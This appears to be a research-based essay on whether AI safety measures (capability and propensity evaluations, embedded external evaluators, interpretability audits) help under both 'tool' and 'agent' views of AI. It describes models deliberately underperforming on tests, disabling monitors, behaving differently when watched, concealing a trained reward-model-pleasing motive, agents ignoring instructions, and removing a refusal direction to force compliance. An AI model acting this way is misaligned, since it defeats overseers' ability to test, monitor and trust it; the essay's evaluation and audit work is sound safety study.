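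The two sides disagree about what their main differences are. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, considers AI's ability to improve itself a central question. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it in their original essay because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. The joint statement therefore shows that people with very different outlooks can agree on policy, but not how much of their disagreement is about agency.

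### What larger groups of experts think

Only a handful of people wrote the joint statement, and all of them wanted to find common ground. Field (2025) surveyed a larger group, 111 AI experts, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Most of the people Field contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten responded. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage about AI, and then rated the statements again. The table shows some of the average ratings from before the reading, by group.

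| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
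| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that someone could always switch a system off. People who expected AI to have self-preservation drives tended to be more concerned about catastrophe.

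These names combine two questions, whether AI has goals and whether people can control it. The groups in the table differ much more on control than on goals. Safety researchers and academics were about a third of a point apart on self-preservation drives but more than a point and a half apart on the off switch. Field's sample included at most about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme, so their averages are rough. Still, the pattern fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say about their own dispute.

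Beliefs in the same cluster may also be only weakly correlated. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must therefore hold mixed views. In the survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% agreed with both statements, assuming the same people rated both. By the same reasoning, at least 20% agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that these risks are overstated.

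Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument that AI might take over. Those who knew the term well were less likely to expect AI to remain a tool (29%, against 41% of the others). But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry could explain why they know the term. The reading passages didn't change opinions much, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether learning the arguments would.

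Field did not ask about particular policies, but an earlier set of interviews covered them. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the research organisation FAR AI, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All of them took the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at least somewhat seriously, but they disagreed about how it might happen. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned system takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, thought that an AI system would take over only if a person asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%, and of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%.

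Their recommendations had more in common. Interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. Tests of models' behaviour and research on governance followed, with four each. The most common proposal for regulation was to require safety tests before companies release new models. Adam Gleave compared AI safety researchers with AI ethicists, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination, and said the two groups usually want the same concrete things, such as more testing and independent audits.

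These interviews predate most of the AI systems people now argue about, and the interviewer warns that the sample was not representative. But they show that support for testing and interpretability was already common among people who disagreed about AI takeover.

### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a theory of how such agreements work among judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and seldom share a philosophy. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he explained that they often reach an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which they agree on a result and a modest reason for it but leave the deeper reasons open. People who want to protect endangered species do the same. Some care about nature for its own sake, some about stable ecosystems and some about medicines that nobody has discovered yet.

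Sunstein's most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, which had to write guidelines for criminal sentences. Some people wanted punishments to reflect how bad each crime was, but the seven commissioners ranked crimes differently. Others wanted to deter crime, but nobody had evidence on how small changes in punishment affect it. The commission gave up on choosing a theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

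This way of deciding saves time and makes losing easier to accept, because a court that rules against people in one case has not rejected their whole outlook. In the same way, Narayanan and Kapoor can support alignment research without conceding that a machine takeover is likely. But Sunstein warns that an agreement may still be bad. The criminal sentences that the commission averaged may have reflected ignorance or prejudice, and both AI camps could be wrong about the value of audits.

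The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religious and moral beliefs support the same basic political principles, each for reasons found in their own beliefs. For example, Catholics may accept certain principles of justice because of their natural law tradition, while secular humanists accept similar principles for other reasons (Legal Theory Lexicon, 2004). In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls wanted something more stable than a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that rests only on each group's interests and so depends on favourable circumstances. If the AI 2027 team supported labour protections only in return for Narayanan and Kapoor's support for alignment research, that would be a modus vivendi, which either side might drop once it no longer needed the other.

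Sunstein points out that Rawls was more interested in people who share abstract principles but disagree about particular questions, while he himself was more interested in people who disagree about principles but can settle particular cases. "People should stay in control of AI" would be the kind of agreement Rawls had in mind, while "An independent auditor must test this model before the company releases it" is closer to Sunstein's.

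### The case for using it in AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI several years before the joint statement. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, were trying to reconcile people who focus on present problems, such as biased algorithms, with people who focus on the long-term dangers of more advanced AI. That isn't the same as the dispute about agency, but the argument has the same structure:

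1. The two groups disagree, and nobody is likely to settle the disagreement soon.
2. Some practical decisions are urgent.
3. Experts have more influence on policy when they are united.
4. Both groups want some of the same policies, for different reasons.
5. They should therefore work together on those policies and leave the deeper disagreement open for now.

Because there is no established test for machine goals, the first premise holds fairly well for agency, though it may not always. The people who wrote the joint statement are working on measurements that would help show which of their two futures is coming, and good measurements would weaken the case for leaving the question open.

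Stix and Maas argue for urgency because AI policy is still flexible, but ideas and interests will harden and the political mood may turn against regulation. They acknowledge that others could reject this judgment. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly over decades might prefer to settle the disagreement first.

The argument that unity helps rests on three historical examples. Scientists who opposed missile defence systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to common policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Biologists and lawyers agreed on standards for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. By contrast, a public quarrel in 2003 between the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley made the whole field look hopelessly divided. But three chosen examples can't establish that unity made the difference, and the treaty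 between the two superpowers had many other causes.

The premise about shared policies is the easiest to check. Stix and Maas suggest four areas: norms for publishing AI research that people could misuse, regulation of military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people believe. People with opposing pictures could still plausibly agree on the last three. Agreement on the first is harder now, because caution about publishing can turn into restrictions on open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

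### When a new case comes up

Stix and Maas list three weaknesses of their proposal. An agreement that leaves out the reasons may be brittle, because nobody knows under what conditions it will break down. It is a stopgap, and a group that settles too early on one policy might never have the conversation that would have led to a better one. It can also be vague, so people may agree on "responsible AI development" without any action following.

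Brittleness is the most serious of these for the dispute about agency. Suppose a company wants a model to run a regional power grid, and the model has already run smaller networks for three years without trouble. Both sides of the joint statement said that current AI should not control critical systems, but they now have to decide whether this record changes their view. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people normally give a technology more responsibility after it does well at less important tasks, so they might count the record in the model's favour. Someone who holds the agentic picture would give the record less weight, because a system that wanted control of the grid would also behave well until it got control. The two sides can't settle the case without going back to the reasons they left out of the statement.

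Bathaee (2007), a critic of Sunstein, raised a similar problem in law. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* argues that courts must theorize after all when they apply such an agreement to a new case, and that the approach doesn't work where courts pay little attention to precedent. AI policy has very few precedents of any kind. Bathaee advises courts to define their decisions precisely, so that later courts don't have to supply their own theory.

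Stix and Maas recommend much the same thing. They want each agreement to cover a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They think the weaknesses limit the method but do not make it unworkable. They do not ask the groups to merge or stop arguing, and they accept that people will eventually need to examine the deeper questions.

That addresses vagueness well, and it would improve the joint statement, which doesn't say which tests auditors should run or whether a hospital's scheduling software counts as a critical system. It only partly addresses brittleness, because no list of tests covers a case that nobody foresaw, but a precise agreement with a review date would at least show people when they had reached its limits. An agreement can also be worth having even if it breaks down after a few years, because a government that has hired technical experts and passed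 a whistleblower protection law still has both.

A year after the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor still supported work on alignment but wanted it to play a smaller role than the AI 2027 team did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and argued for "a broad portfolio of defenses", with alignment as only one part. They consider resilience the most neglected part and want to make it central. They also plan regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, which their original essay had barely discussed. In a first trial, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

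## Do capability evaluations help under both pictures?

Both sides of the joint statement want independent auditors to test models, and the easiest kind of test to agree on is the *capability evaluation*, which shows what a model can do. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can break into a hospital's network. A criminal could tell the model to do this, or, on the agentic picture, the model could do it in pursuit of its own goal. Both attacks require the same skill, so hospitals need better protection if the model has it, and people can worry less about both attacks if it doesn't.

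The two attacks rarely need exactly the same skills, though. A criminal who knows a lot about networks may need help with only one hard step, while a model acting alone has to manage every step and avoid notice. A model can therefore be dangerous when a criminal uses it well before it is dangerous by itself, and a test designed for one danger may use the wrong threshold for the other.

### Time horizons

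METR's *time horizon* is probably the best-known measure of what AI systems can do without help. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Its staff put together self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
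3. The model attempts each task six times, with tools for writing and running code. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
5. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is a number for how steeply success falls off, then

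$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

A hypothetical model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1 would have a 50% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task, 80% at a half-hour task and 20% at an eight-hour task. Real success rates vary more among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

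In METR's original data, horizons doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become nearly too easy for the models, and it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take literally an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

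The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a horizon of ten hours might really be as short as four hours or as long as 23.

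Equal multiples of task length also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take people half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI systems than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

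METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and its researchers have found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. A criminal's plan to rob a bank's customers and a model's plan to escape its developer's control would both be messy, so a long horizon on tidy tasks probably overstates what a model could do in either case. If horizons keep growing eightfold a year, this is reassuring only for a while.

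### Uplift studies

A time horizon describes a model working without help. In an *uplift study*, researchers measure how much a model helps people. They usually give one group access to AI tools and a control group only the ordinary internet, then compare how well each does at a task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, lists ways this can go wrong, such as members of the control group using a chatbot at home or participants having too little incentive to try hard.

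*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

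Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

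A study of biology problems done on a computer had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible.

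In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' chats from the laboratory trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. The novices' lack of hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply, may therefore not fully explain the trial's result. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about current ones.

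Uplift studies seem to suit the non-agentic picture, because a person always sets the aim, but they are also informative under the agentic picture. A model with its own goals would need people to do any laboratory work, and a novice following a chatbot's instructions is a reasonable approximation of that arrangement. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. This is mildly reassuring about misuse, since unskilled users get less out of a model than its scores suggest. But someone worried about models acting on their own would care more about how well the model scores alone.

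Even people who agree that uplift matters may disagree about what counts as uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the idea is too vague for a single yes-or-no answer. It recommends measuring success at many points and closely observing how people use the system. Such observation is especially useful to people who see AI as a tool, because they think the harm depends on what users do. The research on criminals' use of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor want would also help, because studies of laboratory volunteers can't show how many criminals would try, or what they would try first.

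### Does a test measure what people think it measures?

Researchers call this the question of *construct validity*. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, failed on this point because its high score in internal tests partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

High scores in programming and mathematics can mislead in a similar way. A computer can check the answers, which makes these subjects easy to test and easy to train for, since developers can reward a model for every correct answer. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check.

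Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested that kind of work with a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They found two teams with completed but unpublished AI research papers and gave each team's question to an AI agent, which could not look up the answer. The people who graded each agent's paper had spent months on the same problem. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments.

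The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, tried them on small, hand-picked datasets, and gave up on them too early. One had set aside 42 hours to explore and settled on an approach after five. The researchers had also set up an AI reviewer so that the agents could check their drafts. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their money unspent.

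This evidence is weak, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. There were only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and a grader who has already solved a problem one way may dislike another approach. But when the researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways. Companies have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

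People who fear an AI takeover have as much reason to want this kind of test as people who doubt it. If AI can automate AI research, models could become very powerful within a few years, whether or not they have goals. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on the study, discusses the possibility that overall progress is only as fast as its slowest part. But Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress depends on open-ended questions rather than on improving a known score by trial and error, which AI agents already do well. METR has also begun testing models on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

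### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The agentic side also wants *propensity evaluations*, which test what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Suppose a monitoring program supervises a model. A capability evaluation would show whether the model can switch the monitor off when told to. In a propensity evaluation, testers might give the model a job that would go faster without the monitor, say nothing about switching the monitor off, and see whether the model does it anyway.

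People who think of AI as a tool can also use propensity evaluations, because a tool that tends to act in unwanted ways is faulty. The same experiment can provide evidence about both capability and propensity. Kirgis and colleagues set out to measure research ability, but they also read through the agents' code and logs and found that the agents had ignored explicit instructions about page limits and how long to explore. They did not find significant attempts to fake or hide results, and were surprised that the agents readily dropped exciting claims when the data did not support them.

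The two sides differ more about what such behaviour means. If a model switches off its monitor, someone on the non-agentic side will look for a badly specified task or a gap in its training, and expect fixing that to fix the behaviour. Someone on the agentic side will worry that the model has an aim that would lead to similar behaviour elsewhere. They will also wonder whether good behaviour in a test is much evidence of good behaviour outside it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Some researchers hope to get around this by examining a model's internals during the test.

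### What a passed test shows

A model passes a test for a dangerous ability by failing to do the dangerous task. That failure is more reassuring if the model performed as well as it could.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators give a new model a 50% chance of having some dangerous ability, and that their test detects the ability 90% of the time when a model has it and tries its best. If the model fails the test, the probability that it has the ability falls from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose that a model with the ability would deliberately hold back 30% of the time. The test would then miss the ability 37% of the time rather than 10%, and a failed test would lower the probability only to about 27%.

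If the model succeeds at the dangerous task, however, the evaluators learn that it has the ability, whether or not they think it has goals. Capability evaluations are therefore closest to neutral when they find a dangerous ability. The two sides should respond in much the same way to a model that can design a weapon, but they may disagree about one that apparently can't.

Even on the non-agentic picture, a pass applies only to the people, tools and instructions in the test, and someone may later find a better way to use the same model. A developer could reasonably release a model that gave novices no useful help, but would need to test it again after connecting it to laboratory equipment or new software. On the agentic picture, the developer would also need some reason to believe that the model had tried to do well on the test.

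Once a model clearly has a dangerous ability, the two sides need different evidence. If only users can use the ability to cause harm, the developer can concentrate on screening customers and blocking dangerous requests. If the model might also cause harm with it unprompted, the developer also needs propensity evaluations, where a pass is least convincing, or controls that would work even if the model resisted them.

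A pass may also do harm if people treat it as stronger evidence than it is. A company that releases a model because it passed a weak test could be worse off than one that ran no test and stayed cautious. Capability evaluations are therefore a no-regret measure only if decision-makers treat a pass as limited evidence. Running them also carries some risk, because testing whether a model can attack computers means letting it try, and one such evaluation in 2026 led to a real breach.

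Companies often turn test results into decisions by setting a threshold in advance, but whether a model has crossed it can be a matter of judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent, since an early warning should come before the danger does, but a company might understandably read the same evidence more favourably.

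### Evaluators inside the companies

That is one reason to want outsiders to do the testing. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model could do damage inside the company long before release, and too narrow, because many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. The point about procedures should appeal to both sides, because a company that doesn't watch how its models behave may also miss an employee who is misusing them.

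In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to examine its safety evidence and publish their conclusions because it can't publish all of that evidence itself without helping criminals or competitors. The company can't veto METR's reports but can remove some kinds of information, such as customer data. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

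OpenAI announced a pilot programme a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align or control them, which is a question from the agentic picture. Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is again a question of construct validity, which matters to anyone who relies on the tests.

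Much of the access given to outside evaluators can be useful under both pictures. The outside tests OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 covered cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, which matter for misuse, as well as deception and attempts to escape oversight. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped reanalyse the laboratory trial. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

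Companies still decide how much evaluators can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily, but says the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

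Even when evaluators get generous access, the public cannot check their results. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and concluded that it might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is sensible under either picture, but without the evidence, outsiders who might interpret it differently mostly have to trust METR's interpretation.

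## Does interpretability research help under both pictures?

Interpretability researchers look inside a model, which could give evaluators evidence that behavioural tests miss. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called *activations*. Its developers can record all of these numbers but can't easily tell what they mean.

### Reading and changing activations

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model represents statements as true or false. They give it many statements whose truth they already know, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and record the activations at the end of each one. Then they look for the weighted sum of activations that best separates the true statements from the false ones. If *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights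 and *b* a constant, the probe's estimate for a new statement is

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

A hypothetical model might have only two activations. The first is usually near 1 for true statements and near −1 for false ones, while the second depends on the topic. Training the probe might then give the first a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 0, with *b* at 0. For a new statement with a first activation of 0.8, the probe's estimate is 92%.

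The probe may have picked up something other than truth, such as how often people repeat a statement. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on popular falsehoods, like the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. But as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, even a probe that passes this check establishes only a correlation. The model may carry the information without using it.

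To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects in its activations, researchers *intervene*, which means changing the activations and watching the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment on a network that played the board game Othello. Probes could detect from the network's activations whether a given square held a black tile. When the researchers changed the activations to match a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

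Some interventions change less than they seem to. In another experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when completing a sentence about a tower in Rome.

A probe can find only what someone has thought to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder* can also find concepts that nobody specified in advance. Most single neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a separate network to convert the activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then to rebuild the originals from that list. When Anthropic did this with its model Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoder turned some 10,000 activations into 34 million possible *features*, of which only about 100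 were active at a time, by Chalmers's rough figures. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Just under half of the features seemed to have a recognisable meaning, though Claude itself interpreted them.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The best versions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

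In one test, the text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it started the line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. But the training doesn't require the text to be true, and it sometimes contains invented details, so the researchers trust themes that recur over several words more than single claims.

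### Uses that don't depend on machine goals

Sharkey and colleagues, a group of more than two dozen researchers from AI companies, nonprofits and universities, list several aims for interpretability research. The aims include auditing models, finding biases, steering behaviour, extracting scientific knowledge, and explaining automated decisions to the people affected. Someone who sees AI as a tool can want all of these.

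Debugging is the clearest case of interpretability research helping under both pictures. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The texts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extracted referred to the foreign language well before the model switched to it, as if the user were not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. A developer can fix such data without deciding whether the model "believed" anything about its users.

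*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, adds some practical reasons. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, so they cannot use models that nobody can explain. Models also predict DNA and protein data well without giving biologists much insight, and interpretability could help extract what the models have learned. It might also show what dangerous knowledge a model has, and help developers block the tricks people use to get at it.

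An explanation that satisfies a researcher may not help someone whose loan application was rejected. Chalmers distinguishes these two kinds of explanation, and a list of active features is the researcher's kind. The applicant wants to know which facts counted against them and what they could change. Interpretability tools are better suited to studying bias, because a researcher could alter a feature that corresponds to an applicant's ethnicity and see whether the decision changes.

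The research can also help attackers. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) mentions the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. If that is right, anyone with a copy of the weights, including a criminal, can remove the direction and make the model comply with harmful requests. Even if AI systems have no goals, interpretability research is therefore a no-regret measure only if its benefits outweigh this risk.

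### Audits for hidden objectives

Amodei's larger worry is that a model might learn to deceive people or seek power. Testing its behaviour is an unreliable way to detect this, and he compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. A concealed aim might still show up in the model's activations.

He also concedes that, as of April 2025, nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI systems in real use. That left only theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. Better interpretability tools could supply some of the missing evidence, so people on both sides, and those who have not taken a side, have a reason to support the work. The case for keeping options open depends on being able to learn whether AI systems have goals, and interpretability is one of the few measures that might make that possible.

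In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim by planting one. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and they trained it in two stages:

1. The model read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all *reward models* supposedly share. Reward models are the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The biases ranged from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
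2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The resulting model had dozens of odd habits and one motive behind them, to please the grader. Four teams of auditors investigated the model without knowing the motive, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. But according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

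Interpretability's role is also unclear. Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI auditors, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the target model but failed with one whose training text left out the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. In a real case, that data might not contain an incriminating document.

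Anthropic therefore repeated the audit with its own tool, which it trained only on generic text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors who could not see the target's training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

That is progress, but it's useful mainly when the auditor finds something. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor who would detect an existing motive 15% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls only to 46%. Ten audits that all found nothing would lower it to about 16% if their errors were independent, but repeated runs of the same tool would probably miss the same things.

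The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. They trained their tool on the part of the network where earlier work had located the relevant feature, and versions trained on a later part did not reveal the motive. Auditors who could search the text from the first stage of training did well without the tool because they came across the fake Oxford study almost immediately. Those who could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and looked mostly there.

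In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues published a broader test, which did not include the new tool. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's behaviour. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58% of the time with the best aid, a second model that wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue. The continuations often revealed the behaviour without the investigator having to look inside the target.

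Interpretability tools helped on some of the easier models but not on those trained most thoroughly not to confess. An intervention meant to make the models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time.

Both experiments used flaws that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think narrow training may leave traces that are easier to find.

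These audits also matter under the non-agentic picture, because a planted objective is what a malicious designer would produce. One of the 14 behaviours is subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. A government or a dishonest employee could train such a preference into a widely used model, and the people who relied on it would want an auditor to find the preference whether or not the model had goals.

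### What would a goal look like inside a network?

The two uses start to differ when auditors have to say what they have found. Chalmers points out that they need to know more than which concepts are active in a system. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Auditors who know the whole statement still need to know how the system treats it, because a system that represents a war as having broken out is very different from one that has the war as its goal.

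A developer who is fixing a fault often doesn't need to know whether a feature corresponds to a habit or an aim. For example, Anthropic used an autoencoder to find a feature that is active when Claude flatters people. Chalmers notes that a model could flatter without having any concept of flattery, so the feature may correspond to a habit rather than an aim. Turning the feature down might reduce the flattery in either case, but someone looking for a concealed aim needs to know which it is.

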